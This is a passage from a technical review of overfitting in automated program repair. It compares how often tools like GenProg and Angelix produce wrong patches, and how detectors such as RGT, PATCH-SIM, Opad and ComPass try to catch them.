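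The repair tools had 13 to 18 tests per program, as many as the instructor's tests and KLEE's combined. GenProg found a plausible patch for 127 faulty programs and a correct one for 30 of them, counting a program if any of ten runs succeeded. Angelix found plausible patches for 89 programs and correct ones for 23. Nopol, a Java tool that repairs conditions, found plausible patches for 32 and correct ones for 6. About three quarters or more of the apparent repairs were therefore wrong, even though the tools had more tests than Smith and colleagues had given them. The true share may be higher, because Zemín and colleagues counted a patch as correct if Pex found no violation, and Pex does not check every input.

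They also checked the patches that Le and colleagues had released. Of 2,120 distinct patches, 422 passed the IntroClass tests, but 342 of these (81 per cent) were wrong according to Pex. Most of the 422 were for one assignment, finding the smallest of four numbers, where 272 of 283 were wrong. In the other two assignments, 70 of 139 were wrong. Held-out tests miss many overfitting patches, but how many they miss varies a lot from program to program.

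All of this evidence comes from small programs, and all but the contest entries are tiny. Zemín and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since a tool that fails on 30-line programs is unlikely to do better on large ones. That is plausible but not certain. GenProg builds its patches from code elsewhere in the program, so it has little to choose from in a student's homework, although Smith and colleagues gave it more code to copy and saw no improvement. Large programs also have very different test suites, as PHP shows. The percentages therefore apply only to the tools and programs tested. More recent systems overfit too. Wu and colleagues review an experiment with two language models in which, among patches that had passed generated tests, 22 per cent of one model's and 33 per cent of the other's failed withheld tests.

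### More tests

Smith and colleagues found that patches passed more of the held-out tests when the tool had received a larger share of the instructor's tests. The trend was statistically significant for both tools, but the number of tests explained little of the variation between patches.

Le and colleagues saw a smaller effect and concluded that semantics-based tools might be safer with weak test suites. Their counts do not support this very well. On Codeflaws, 88 per cent of Angelix's patches overfitted with a quarter of the tests, 79 per cent with three quarters and, in the main experiment, 54 per cent with all of them. On IntroClass, the figures were 84, 79 and 75 per cent. CVC4 and Enumerative showed no such steady decline on Codeflaws.

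Neither study could vary the number of tests much, because the instructor's suites have at most nine tests and the suites visible to Codeflaws contestants average three. Zemín and colleagues added about 100 or about 1,000 tests per program, in most cases covering every input within a small range, such as all combinations of three numbers from −2 to 2. They took the expected results from a correct version of each program.

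| Correct patches among the plausible ones | Nopol | Angelix |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 6 of 32 | 23 of 89 |
| About 100 more tests | 6 of 8 | 33 of 36 |
| About 1,000 more tests | 6 of 8 | 16 of 20 |

The formula predicts this when f falls. With 100 extra tests, 92 per cent of Angelix's plausible patches were correct, up from 26 per cent. Nopol produced 24 fewer wrong patches and the same correct ones. Angelix repaired ten more programs, probably because the extra tests ruled out wrong patches where it would otherwise have stopped.

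With 1,000 extra tests, Angelix repaired fewer programs than it had with the original suite. It reached the two-hour limit on 69 programs, up from 5. More tests make each plausible patch more trustworthy, but they take time the tool could have spent searching.

GenProg's results are harder to explain. With 100 extra tests, it produced plausible patches for 256 programs, twice as many as before, but only 10 were correct. None of its 67 plausible patches for the median program was correct. Yet inputs from −2 to 2 are enough to put three numbers in every possible order, with and without ties, so a program that only compares its inputs should pass all those tests only if it is correct. Zemín and colleagues attribute the increase to the randomness of GenProg's search. A problem in the experimental set-up seems at least as likely, and these figures are weak evidence about the effect of more tests.

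In practice, there is rarely a correct version of the program to supply the expected results. Yu and colleagues found that without one, automatically generated tests reduce regression introduction but do little about incomplete fixing. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* argues that overfitting is unavoidable wherever tests are used in place of a full specification. That argument is about whether overfitting can be ruled out entirely, so it is compatible with the large improvement in the table.

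### Who wrote the tests

Smith and colleagues also swapped the two suites, so the tools built patches with KLEE's tests and the instructor's tests were held out. Both tools' patches did much worse, and this was the largest effect in the study.

Part of the difference might come from the held-out tests, because the swap replaced those too, and the instructor's may be harder to pass. But one of the median programs shows a real weakness in the generated suite. The student's version ended without returning an answer when the first number was larger than the second and the third was the median. GenProg's patch made it return the third number in almost every case where the first was larger than the second, whether or not the third was the median.

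| Input | Suite | Right answer | Student's version | GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | KLEE | 1 | none | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | instructor | 6 | none | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | instructor | 6 | 6 | **8** |
| 8, 6, 2 | instructor | 6 | 6 | **2** |

The first row is the only one of KLEE's six tests in which the first number is larger than the second, so the patch passes the whole suite. The instructor's tests include all six orders of 2, 6 and 8, and two of them expose the regression. KLEE generated its tests to reach every branch of the instructor's solution, but the student's program has different branches, and a test can reach a branch without showing whether the branch's condition is correct.

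With another random seed and the same tests, GenProg produced a correct patch, which returns the third number only when neither of the others is the median. The patch still contains checks for equal numbers that Smith and colleagues call incorrect, but the checks are harmless because when two of the three numbers are equal, their value is always the median. GenProg thus produced one correct patch and one overfitting patch from the same tests, and only the random seed differed.

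The origin of the tests had a less consistent effect on semantics-based tools. With the instructor's tests, 75 per cent of Angelix's patches overfitted. With KLEE's tests, either 73 or 79 per cent did, depending on which of two conflicting figures in the paper is right. For CVC4 and Enumerative, the rate rose from about 80 per cent with the instructor's tests to about 95 per cent with KLEE's.

### How good the program was before the repair

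A bad patch can do more damage to a program that already passes most of its tests. If the program passes nine of ten held-out tests, a patch can make at most one more pass but can cause up to nine to fail.

Smith and colleagues compared each program's results on held-out tests before and after repair. RSRepair's patches did more damage the better the original program was, and for programs that already passed most of their tests, a patch was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. They drew the same conclusion about GenProg, although its results trended slightly in the opposite direction. On average, GenProg broke more tests than it fixed in programs that had passed fewer than 75 per cent of the tests, and it produced almost no net gain in programs above that level.

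The RSRepair result is worrying for practical use because software that people rely on usually passes nearly all of its tests. It would be useful to know whether the same holds for large programs, where a small patch affects a much smaller part of the program's behaviour.

### Smaller patches, voting and human programmers

GenProg's developers had suggested that removing unnecessary edits from a finished patch would reduce overfitting. A short patch has less room to special-case the tested inputs. Smith and colleagues compared patches before and after this step and found no significant difference in how many held-out tests the patches passed. This may be because a very small patch can still delete a feature, as described in the previous section.

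When GenProg had found at least three patches for the same program and tests, they also tried running all of them on each input and taking the most common answer. This did no better than the individual patches. Voting slightly improved RSRepair's results, but only for patches built with KLEE's tests, and those patches were poor to begin with. Voting helps only if the patches make different mistakes, and patches that satisfy the same weak tests often make the same ones.

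Smith and colleagues also evaluated the students' own repairs, using each student's last submission as the patch. The students had read the assignment, and the grading system told them how many of the instructor's tests they had passed but not what the tests were. Many of their programs still failed KLEE's tests. The students' patches varied more in quality than the tools' patches, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many held-out tests they passed. The students were beginners, so this comparison is weak evidence about professional developers.

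## Exposing wrong patches by running more tests

Tools can generate thousands of new test inputs for a patched program, but each test also needs an expected result, which is much harder to produce automatically. An *overfitting detector*, a tool that tries to sort plausible patches into correct and overfitting ones, therefore needs a substitute for the expected result. Detectors that run the patched program differ mainly in what they use as the oracle. Some compare the program with the developers' own fix. Others look for crashes, measure how much the patch has changed the program's execution, or assume that the faulty program handles most inputs correctly.

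### Comparing with the developers' fix

If a reference patch exists, it can supply the expected result for any input. *Differential testing* means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and examining where their results differ.

*Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation* (Xin and Reiss, 2017) introduced DiffTGen, a detector of this kind. It searches for inputs on which the faulty and patched programs behave differently, then checks the patched program's output on those inputs against an oracle, normally the developers' version. If the output is wrong, DiffTGen returns the input and the right output as a new test. Xin and Reiss suggest adding this test to the suite so that the repair tool cannot produce a similar patch again.

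The search looks for inputs that the patch affects, so it is better suited to finding regression introduction than incomplete fixing. In the stock check, the faulty program and the version with the check deleted handle an order of 11 from a stock of 10 differently, so the search can expose that patch. But the faulty program and the patch with the exception for 10 both wrongly reject an order of 4 from a stock of 4, so the search does not target that order. It could still catch the patch through an order of 10 from a stock of 4.

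Xin and Reiss tried DiffTGen on 89 patches from four Java repair tools. They considered 79 likely to be overfitting, and DiffTGen generated tests that exposed 39 of them. Wu and colleagues caution that nobody had established that all 79 were wrong. The other 40 remain undecided, so 39 of 79 is not strictly a detection rate.

Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, evaluated a simpler method, random testing with ground truth (RGT), on many more patches. A test generator runs the developers' version on new inputs and records its behavior as assertions. Ye and colleagues run these tests on the developers' version three more times and discard any that fail, since their results are not stable. They run the remaining tests on the patched program and label the patch as overfitting if any test fails.

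They used two test generators for Java, EvoSuite, which evolves tests to reach as many of the program's branches as possible, and Randoop, which strings together random method calls. Thirty runs of each generator on 117 faults from Defects4J produced about 4.5 million tests. They ran these tests on 638 patches from 14 repair tools. Earlier researchers had labelled 381 of the patches as overfitting and 257 as correct.

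RGT caught 274 of the 381 overfitting patches, or 72 per cent. EvoSuite's tests alone caught 248 and Randoop's caught 118. DiffTGen caught 143 of the 381, partly because it compares only the values computed at particular statements, so it misses patches that make the program throw an exception or run out of memory. It also missed 16 patches for one fault in a charting library because the changed lines produced no value to compare. The comparison is rough, though, because DiffTGen had less time to search for inputs, and Ye and colleagues had to automate part of its configuration and found that small differences in it could change the results.

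RGT did worst on the Closure compiler, where it caught 9 of 37 overfitting patches, compared with 265 of 344 in the other projects. A compiler needs complicated data structures as input, which are hard for the generators to build, and many of Closure's methods are private, so the generated tests can't easily reach them. Overall, the test suites that caught an overfitting patch covered an average of 84 per cent of the branches in the faulty classes, while those that missed one covered 51 per cent.

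Generating the tests took 246 hours of computing time, nearly 90 per cent of the total. But the tests depend only on the developers' version, so researchers can reuse them for any later patch to the same fault. Tests that other researchers had already published caught 219 of the 381 patches.

### Wrong labels and false alarms

RGT also flagged 16 of the 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct. Ye and colleagues examined all 16 and concluded that 10 were wrong. The researchers who had supplied the labels agreed about all 10.

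Two of the ten patches were for a fault in a text-formatting method. The developers had fixed it by adding one statement inside an `if` block. The repair tool added the same statement one line too early in one patch and two lines too early in the other, so it ran whether or not the condition held. On some inputs, the patched program ran out of memory. Someone reading the code could easily miss the mistake, but running it on the right input makes the failure obvious.

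The other six alarms were false, for four different reasons:

- One test set a required accuracy to a negative number. The program compares this value with absolute values, so a negative number makes no sense, but the generator had no way of knowing that.
- Two patches threw the exception that the test expected, but from a different function.
- One patch calculated a logarithm that the developers' version looks up in a table, and the results differed in the fifteenth decimal place.
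- In two cases the developers' version was itself imperfect. One of these patches reported an illegal value that the developers' version silently ignored, so the patch was arguably better than the reference.

Ye and colleagues give the false alarm rate as 6 in 257, or 2.3 per cent. But 160 of those patches were textually identical to the developers' fix, so no stable test could have told them apart. Twelve of the other 97 were wrong, including two that RGT missed and Ye and colleagues found by reading the code. The remaining 85 were correct but differed from the developers' fix, and RGT raised a false alarm on 6 of them, or 7 per cent. This is the more useful figure for a repair tool that writes its own solutions.

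A difference from the reference patch is therefore a good reason to inspect a patch, but it does not prove the patch is wrong. PatchDiff, which compares coding agents' patches with the developers' versions, has the same problem.

A detector called Invalidator uses the reference patch differently. It monitors runs of the faulty program, the developers' version and the patched program, and infers conditions that always held in each. In the stock check, a condition inferred from the developers' version might be that the program never accepts an order larger than the stock. Invalidator classifies a patch as overfitting if it breaks a condition that describes correct behaviour or preserves one that describes the faulty behaviour. If this comparison is inconclusive, a second stage classifies the patch from its code. The inferred conditions can be wrong if the observed runs cover too few inputs.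 For instance, if no run includes an order larger than the stock, deleting the check breaks no condition about such orders.

All of these methods help researchers evaluate a repair tool on old faults, but they are no use to a developer with an open fault because, as Wu and colleagues note, no reference patch exists yet.

### Looking for crashes and memory errors

Opad, a detector for C programs, relies on the fact that a crash is nearly always wrong. It runs the faulty program and a plausible patched version on many unusual generated inputs, and checks for crashes and memory errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved block. *Filtering overfitted automatically-generated patches by using automated test generation*, a thesis by one of Opad's developers, explains that the method looks for patched programs that fail more than the original, because the original may already crash on some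 of the inputs.

According to Wu and colleagues, Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches, or 75 per cent. This is a high proportion for such a limited oracle, but C programs manage their own memory, and a bad patch can easily cause memory errors. Opad could catch patches like the libtiff ones that removed an overflow check, if it generates an image that causes an overflow.

Opad could not catch a patch that makes a program give wrong answers without crashing. The program without the stock check is one example. Deleting a whole feature may make a program crash less often, because less of its code runs. Opad would not flag the patched web server that answers every POST request with an error.

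The results also depend on the programming language. Java prevents most memory errors automatically. When Xiong, Liu and colleagues adapted Opad to Java in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017), they counted any new runtime exception as a crash. This version rejected none of 110 wrong patches with up to 20 generated tests per patch, and 3 with up to 50. Some of this failure may be due to the generated tests, which were often few, rather than to the oracle.

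Opad can also reject a correct patch. Wu and colleagues mention a patch that repaired its target fault but triggered an unrelated fault already in the program. This can happen when the unpatched program stopped before reaching the second fault. Whether the new crash counts against the patch depends on what one expects the patch to do.

Rejecting wrong patches barely increased the number of correct ones. When Opad's developers built it into the repair tool SPR, the tool correctly repaired one more fault. This fits Long and Rinard's finding that SPR could not generate a correct patch for most faults.

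### Measuring how much the execution changes

Xiong and colleagues wanted to detect silent errors as well, without a reference patch. Their method, PATCH-SIM, assumes that a correct patch changes a program's execution more on tests that failed before the patch than on tests that passed, where the program was presumably already doing the right thing and its execution should change little.

PATCH-SIM records the sequence of statements that each test executes before and after the patch. It then finds the longest sequence of statements that occurs in both runs in the same order, allowing gaps, and calculates

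distance = 1 − (length of the longest common sequence) / (length of the longer run)

If a run had ten statements and the patch makes it skip eight of them, the distance is 0.8. If the same statements run in the same order, the distance is 0. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if the distance for any passing test is at least 0.25 or at least the average distance for the failing tests.

Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with a patch for a charting library. The method that draws a pie chart crashed when it had no data. A Java version of Kali, the tool that can only delete, made the method return immediately, so it no longer drew anything. The patched program passed both the test that had failed and an existing test that drew a chart with one missing value, because both checked only that there was no crash. But the existing test ran all the drawing code before the patch and none of it afterwards. PATCH-SIM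 rejects the patch because of this change, which the test's assertion doesn't detect.

To use new inputs as well, PATCH-SIM needs a label for each one, passing if the faulty program handles it correctly and failing if not. A companion method, TEST-SIM, estimates this label by running the faulty program on the new input, finding the original test with the most similar execution, and copying that test's label.

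The stock check shows how this guess can go wrong. The failing test orders 10 items from a stock of 10, and the faulty program wrongly rejects the order. An order of 11 from the same stock takes the same path through the program and is correctly rejected. TEST-SIM labels both orders as failing, so PATCH-SIM treats a change in the program's behaviour on each as a sign of a good patch. Deleting the check changes both results, so wrongly accepting the order of 11 counts in the patch's favour. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that TEST-SIM does not solve the oracle problem, and that an input labelled as failing is unlikely to expose a new fault.

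They evaluated the combined method on 139 patches for Defects4J faults, generated by five repair tools.

| Patches | Number | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches from repair tools | 110 | 62 (56%) |
| Correct patches from repair tools | 29 | 0 |
| Developers' own patches | 194 | 16 (8%) |

Without the generated inputs, PATCH-SIM still rejected 54 of the 110 wrong patches. Most of its success therefore came from observing the original tests more closely, and the generated inputs helped it reject only eight more. The gain may have been small because Randoop produced only about seven usable tests per patch on average. Xiong and colleagues examined the wrong patches that PATCH-SIM missed and attributed more than half of the misses to poor test generation.

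The 29 correct patches are too few to show that PATCH-SIM rarely rejects correct patches. A detector that wrongly rejected 8 per cent of them would still have about a one in twelve chance of keeping all 29. The developers' patches are a larger sample and include more complicated changes. All 16 rejected developers' patches substantially changed which statements the passing tests executed. Ten of them hardly changed the program's behaviour on those tests but made it use different code, for example by calling another method that did the same job. PATCH-SIM cannot distinguish this kind of harmless restructuring from damage.

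A small deletion creates the opposite difficulty, because removing one check from a large program alters only one statement among thousands, and the distance for a passing test stays close to zero. PATCH-SIM is better suited to patches that skip a lot of code, like the one that stopped the program from drawing charts.

Knowing the correct outputs helps considerably. On 20 overfitting patches that both research groups had examined, Ye and colleagues found that RGT, which uses a reference patch, caught 18, and PATCH-SIM, which observes execution instead, caught 10. Two of PATCH-SIM's ten were patches RGT had missed, so observing execution can still help when a reference patch is available.

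### Using the faulty program as the oracle

Developers normally use test generators to record what a program does, then check that later changes don't break anything. Tests generated from a faulty program can be used to check a patch in the same way, since the program usually gives the right result for most inputs. However, some of the behaviour they record is the fault itself. Yu and colleagues give the example of a calculator that subtracts when the first number is 10. A test generated from it asserts that 10 plus 8 is 2.

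For the stock check, a generator might produce these four tests. The second column shows what the faulty program does, which becomes the expected result.

| Order / stock | Recorded result | Right result | Check deleted | Exception for 10 | Comparison corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 9 | accept | accept | passes | passes | passes |
| 11 / 10 | reject | reject | **fails** | passes | passes |
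| 10 / 4 | reject | reject | **fails** | **fails** | passes |
| 4 / 4 | reject | accept | **fails** | passes | **fails** |

The middle two tests are useful because they expose the regressions in the two wrong patches, and the correct patch passes both. The last test is harmful because it passes only if the faulty behaviour remains. The correct patch fails it, and the patch with the exception for 10 passes it because it leaves that part of the fault in place.

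The generator records the faulty program's output as the expected result. For inputs in *I*<sub>correct</sub>, where the faulty program was right, that result is right too, so the tests can catch regressions. The result is wrong for every input in *I*<sub>bug</sub>, and tests on those inputs are the only ones that could expose an incomplete fix. If a repair tool had to satisfy all such tests along with the original suite, the best patch would accept an order of exactly 10 from a stock of exactly 10 and change nothing else, because the added tests would require the fault to remain for every other quantity.

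Yu and colleagues tried to filter out the harmful tests with a method called UnsatGuided. It works with semantics-based repair, which turns tests into logical requirements on the new code, and proceeds as follows:

1. The repair tool produces a patch from the developers' tests alone.
2. EvoSuite generates tests from the faulty program for the files that the patch changes.
3. UnsatGuided adds one generated test to the suite and runs the repair tool again, allowing it twice as long as the first patch took.
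4. If the tool finds a patch, the test stays in the suite. If not, UnsatGuided removes it.
5. After trying every generated test this way, UnsatGuided returns the last patch found.

The idea is that a generated test that requires faulty behaviour will contradict the developers' failing test, which requires that behaviour to change. No patch can then pass both, so UnsatGuided discards the generated test.

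Whether the tests contradict each other depends on which patches the tool can write. If it can only compare the quantity with the stock, no comparison accepts 10 from 10 and rejects 4 from 4, because the quantity equals the stock in both orders. UnsatGuided then correctly discards the test for 4 from 4. But if the tool can also use constants, it can satisfy both tests by making an exception for 10. UnsatGuided then keeps the harmful test, and the tool can no longer return the correct patch. The filter is therefore weaker when the tool can write more kinds of patch.

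### What UnsatGuided changed

Yu and colleagues tested UnsatGuided with the Java repair tool Nopol on 224 faults from Defects4J. Nopol alone found plausible patches for 42 of the faults. They used the developers' versions to correct the expected results in the generated tests, then counted how many of the corrected tests each patch failed with and without UnsatGuided. The repair process never used the corrected tests.

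| | Regression introduction | Incomplete fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Original patches with the problem | 19 | 13 |
| Improved | 16 | 2 |
| Unchanged | 2 | 9 |
| Worse | 1 | 2 |

Of the 16 patches that improved, 6 no longer caused any regressions in the tests. Another patch caused none at first but later caused some.

These results match the stock check. Generated tests helped a great deal in preserving behaviour that was already right, but hardly helped to fix the fault. In one of the two cases where incomplete fixing got worse, the original patch failed 49 of the corrected tests, and the new patches failed about 18 more on average.

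UnsatGuided tended to fail where filtering mattered most. EvoSuite generated at least one harmful test for 17 of the 42 faults. UnsatGuided removed all the harmful tests for only four of these faults, and in those cases Nopol's original patch already handled the tests' inputs correctly. For the other 13, the original patch still got some of the inputs wrong, so it did not conflict with the tests that asserted the wrong result. UnsatGuided removed none of the harmful tests for 11 of these faults and only one for each of the other two. It also discarded many good tests, since the repair tool can run out of time before finding a patch.

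Reducing regressions seldom made a patch correct. Nopol's original patches were correct for two faults. With UnsatGuided, Yu and colleagues found a correct patch for one more, although they inspected only one of the changed patches for each fault. Fourteen other original patches were wrong but passed every generated test, even with the expected results corrected. A better oracle would not have been enough to catch these patches, because the generator never produced an input that exposed them.

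For 28 of the 42 faults, UnsatGuided took an hour or less on average, but for three it took more than ten hours.

*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on the same project, also describes MinImpact, a variant for generate-and-validate tools. These tools can list many plausible patches, so MinImpact generates tests from the faulty program and returns the patch that fails the fewest. A correct patch may well fail one of these tests, and MinImpact does not reject it for a single failure. But it still favours patches that change the program's behaviour as little as possible. In the stock check, it would prefer the corrected comparison to the deletion, which fails three of the four tests in the table. It would rank a narrow exception for 10 from 10 higher still, because that patch fails none of them. Overall, the paper found that generated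 tests changed which patch the tools returned, but were not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones.

### Asking a language model for the expected result

To expose an incomplete fix without a reference patch, a detector needs inputs similar to those that caused the original failure and an expected result that doesn't come from the faulty program. FixCheck tries to supply both. It randomly varies the inputs in the developers' failing test to create similar tests, and a language model writes their assertions. FixCheck then runs these tests on the patched program and prioritizes those whose failures resemble the original one, since they are more likely to show that part of the fault remains.

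For the stock check, FixCheck could change the order of 10 from a stock of 10 into an order of 4 from a stock of 4. The original test shows that a customer may buy the entire stock, so a language model might well write that the program should accept this order too. The test would then expose the patch's special case for 10. A test generated from the faulty program would miss it, because it would expect the order to be rejected. But the expected result comes from the model and may be wrong. In that case a correct patch fails the test, and the failure may still resemble the original one.

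## Judging a patch from its code

Some detectors don't need expected results because they examine how a patch changes the code instead of running it. This is usually much faster, but it works only if correct patches look different from overfitting ones. The methods make different assumptions about what that difference is.

### Forbidden edits

The simplest assumption is that certain edits are almost never right. Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016), in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, inspected the patches that GenProg and SPR had produced for GenProg's benchmark. Every overfitting patch had at least one of 14 simple features, and almost none of the correct patches did. They condensed these features into seven rules, which they call anti-patterns. A repair tool may not:

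- delete a `return`, an `exit`, an assertion or a call to an error function
- delete an `if` statement, a `switch` or a loop
- delete the only statement in a block
- delete an assignment to a variable that a later `if` checks
- delete the line that updates a loop's counter
- insert a `return` or `goto` anywhere except at the end of a block
- add a condition that is always true or always false

GenProg deleted an `if` statement in 28 per cent of its overfitting patches. SPR more often disabled code without deleting it, and 39 per cent of its overfitting patches added a condition that is always false.

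In the stock check example, the second rule blocks the patch that deletes the check. The patch that adds an exception for 10 breaks no rule, because its condition is an ordinary one that is true for some orders and false for others. The rules target functionality deletion and do little about incomplete fixing.

Tan and colleagues built the rules into both tools and ran them on real faults from 12 C programs. The table shows how many faults got each kind of patch.

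| | GenProg | GenProg with rules | SPR | SPR with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | 3 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| Overfitting patch | 73 | 70 | 59 | 57 |

The totals hardly changed, because a tool barred from returning one bad patch keeps searching and often returns another. But the new patches were less destructive and more useful as hints. With the rules, GenProg removed less functionality for 19 faults. Among the faults where its patch differed from the original tool's, it edited the same line as the developers for 15, while the original did so for one.

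SPR can return several patches for one fault. On one of the two benchmarks, the rules cut its total from 87 patches to 54, and all 33 removed patches were wrong. But neither tool found a correct patch for any fault in that benchmark, so the rules had no correct patches to block. *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* reports that such rules reduced one Java tool's plausible patches from 67 to 29 across 14 faults, which is an improvement only if the removed patches were wrong.

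The rules sometimes block a correct patch. The correct patch for one PHP fault deletes an `if` statement, which the second rule forbids. The original GenProg found this patch, but GenProg with the rules returned a wrong one. The rules helped with another PHP fault, where SPR had inserted an early `return`. Once the rules blocked that edit, SPR found the correct patch.

Forbidding all deletions is not a good substitute for the rules. When Tan and colleagues tried this with GenProg, some of its patches inserted an early `return` instead, which skipped many lines of code.

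### Closeness to the original code

Programmers usually get most of a program right, so we might expect a correct patch to change little. The repair tool S3, for example, measures the distance between a patch and the original code in six ways.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness*, studied this idea with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of text or code, so that similar pieces get similar numbers. Treating the embeddings of the faulty and patched code as vectors *u* and *v*, they calculated

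similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and decreases as they diverge. They embedded only the changed lines and a few lines around them, because a small patch makes almost no difference to the embedding of a whole file. A detector can then reject any patch whose similarity is below a chosen threshold. Tian and colleagues cite a small earlier experiment in which such a filter removed 45 per cent of the incorrect patches for 40 one-line faults.

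In the stock check, judging patches by their textual similarity to the original code favours the correct one, since changing `>=` to `>` removes only one character. But if the fault is a missing feature, this measure may favour a one-line special case for the failing test over a correct patch that needs many new lines.

### Naturalness

Language models predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Researchers call code natural if a model gives its tokens high probabilities. A common measure is the average surprise per token,

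−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token | preceding tokens)

where *n* is the number of tokens. The assumption is that wrong code tends to look unusual, and so has a higher score. In the stock check, the exception `quantity != 10` would probably score badly, because stock checks rarely mention a particular number. Deleting the check leaves only ordinary code, so the measure would probably miss that patch.

Naturalness is even less useful if a language model wrote the patch. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) tested a naturalness detector on patches from RepairLLaMA, a repair tool built on a language model. The detector accepted 79 per cent of the correct patches, but also 77 per cent of the overfitting ones. They suggest this may be because patches from language models look more natural than those from older tools. A language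 model writes code by choosing likely tokens, so even its wrong patches tend to look ordinary.

### Prophet's ranking model

Prophet learns what correct patches look like from patches that people have written. Long and Rinard trained it on 777 fixes from eight open-source C projects (*Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, 2016). When they tested Prophet on one of these projects, they left that project's fixes out of the training data.

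Prophet describes each candidate patch by 3,515 yes-or-no features. Some record the kind of edit and the kinds of statement near it, such as a new condition placed around a function call. Most record how the patch and the nearby code use the same variable or constant. The features leave out the variables' names, so what Prophet learns from one project can apply to another. It ranks the candidates by

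score = (1 − β)<sup>*r*</sup> × exp(φ · θ)

*r* is the position of the edited statement in the fault localization ranking, and β is 0.02, so moving a statement 35 places down the ranking roughly halves its score. φ is the list of features, each 1 for yes or 0 for no, and θ contains a weight for each feature. Training chooses weights that make the human fixes as probable as possible compared with the other edits Prophet could have made at or near the same place.

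The learned weights favour patches that check a value that nearby code passes to a function, or a pointer that nearby code uses. They count against patches that check a global variable or change a variable that nearby code also changes.

The PHP fault that SPR repaired only with Tan's rules shows how this works. PHP programs can call `isset(str[1000])` to ask whether a string has a character at that position. If the string was too short, the interpreter reported an error when it should simply have answered no. In simplified form, the two competing patches are:

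```
correct:      if (type != 3) report the error
              set the result to an empty string

overfitting:  if (type != 3) return
              report the error
              set the result to an empty string
```

The overfitting patch sometimes returns before setting the result. It still passes all 6,957 tests, because the test that failed before the patch does not check that result. Prophet ranks it below the correct patch because Prophet's weights penalise a `return` inserted before an assignment.

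Within 12 hours, Prophet found a correct patch for 18 of the 19 faults that had one in its search space. Long and Rinard also tried other ways of ordering the same candidates:

| Order of candidates | Faults where the first plausible patch was correct | Average position of the first correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7 | top 42% |
| Fault localization only | 8 | top 21% |
| SPR's hand-written rules | 11 | top 18% |
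| Prophet without the variable and constant features | 10 | top 12% |
| Prophet | 15 | top 12% |

The features for variables and constants matter because plausible patches often make the same kind of edit with different variables. For 5 of the 19 faults, every plausible patch that Prophet found was correct, so the order affected only the search time.

Ranking candidate patches does not show whether any of them is correct. Prophet found plausible patches for 39 of the benchmark's 69 faults, and the first one was correct for 15 of those faults and wrong for the other 24. Prophet's ranking also reflects the habits of the programmers whose fixes it learned from. It could generate the patch that correctly removes Python's support for two-digit years, but ranked it low because few of those fixes consisted only of deletions.

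### Classifiers trained on labelled patches

Prophet learns only from correct patches, whereas a classifier learns from patches that researchers have labelled as correct or overfitting, then predicts which label fits each new patch.

One such classifier, ODS, uses 202 hand-chosen features, which cover the operators, variables and statements in the patch, the code around it, and common types of repair such as adding a check for a missing value. Tian and colleagues instead fed embeddings from BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text, to a simple statistical classifier. On 1,000 labelled patches, its AUC was about 0.8, which means it scores a random correct patch above a random overfitting one about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

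ComPass, which Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ComPass*, also uses BERT but first trains it further on code. It works as follows:

1. ComPass takes 485,106 pieces of unlabelled Java code and rewrites them with 18 rules that should not change what the code does. For example, it renames a variable or turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop.
2. It trains BERT to give a piece of code and its rewritten version similar embeddings, and to give unrelated pieces different ones. This is known as contrastive learning.
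3. BERT then embeds the faulty code and the patched code. ComPass combines the two embeddings in six ways, including their difference, which represents what the patch changed.
4. A small neural network turns the result into two probabilities, one for "correct" and one for "overfitting", and ComPass returns the more probable label.
5. ComPass trains this network and BERT together on labelled patches, adding rewritten copies to enlarge the training set.

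In step 2, training reduces the loss

−log [exp(*s*<sup>+</sup>) / (exp(*s*<sup>+</sup>) + Σ exp(*s*<sup>−</sup>))]

where *s*<sup>+</sup> is the similarity between a piece of code and its rewritten version, and each *s*<sup>−</sup> is its similarity to an unrelated piece. The purpose is to keep the classifier from changing its verdict because of a variable name or the style of a loop.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues tested ComPass on 2,274 patches for Defects4J faults, of which 1,169 were correct and 1,105 overfitting. They split the patches into five parts and tested ComPass on each part after training it on the other four. ComPass labelled 88.4 per cent of the patches correctly. It caught 88.7 per cent of the overfitting patches, and 87.5 per cent of the patches it flagged were overfitting.

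These scores are less impressive than they look. Zhang, Shang and colleagues included developers' patches to balance the two classes, so developers wrote 965 of the 1,169 correct patches. Repair tools wrote the other 204 and all the overfitting ones. A classifier that called every developer's patch correct and every tool's patch overfitting would therefore be right 91 per cent of the time, which is better than ComPass, but it would be useless for choosing among a tool's patches. ComPass may have learned more than the difference between human and machine style, but its overall accuracy does not show that it did.

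Its accuracy also dropped on unfamiliar projects. It was 81 per cent for patches to a charting library when the labelled training patches came only from other projects.

In one of its mistakes, ComPass labelled a patch correct although the added code could never run. The faulty method converted text to a number and mishandled text beginning with two minus signs. The patch added a check for missing text just after a line that already handled it. Adding a missing check is a common way to fix a fault, so the patch looked sensible. Recognising that this check was redundant requires knowing what the earlier line does.

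### Other ways of representing the code

A richer description of the code might help a classifier notice such problems. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of description by training more than 500 models, apparently on the same 2,274 patches. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each kind of description.

| Description of the code | Best accuracy |
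|---|---|
| Hand-made features, including word frequencies | 80.4% |
| Sequence of tokens | 82.5% |
| Tree showing the grammatical structure | 82.9% |
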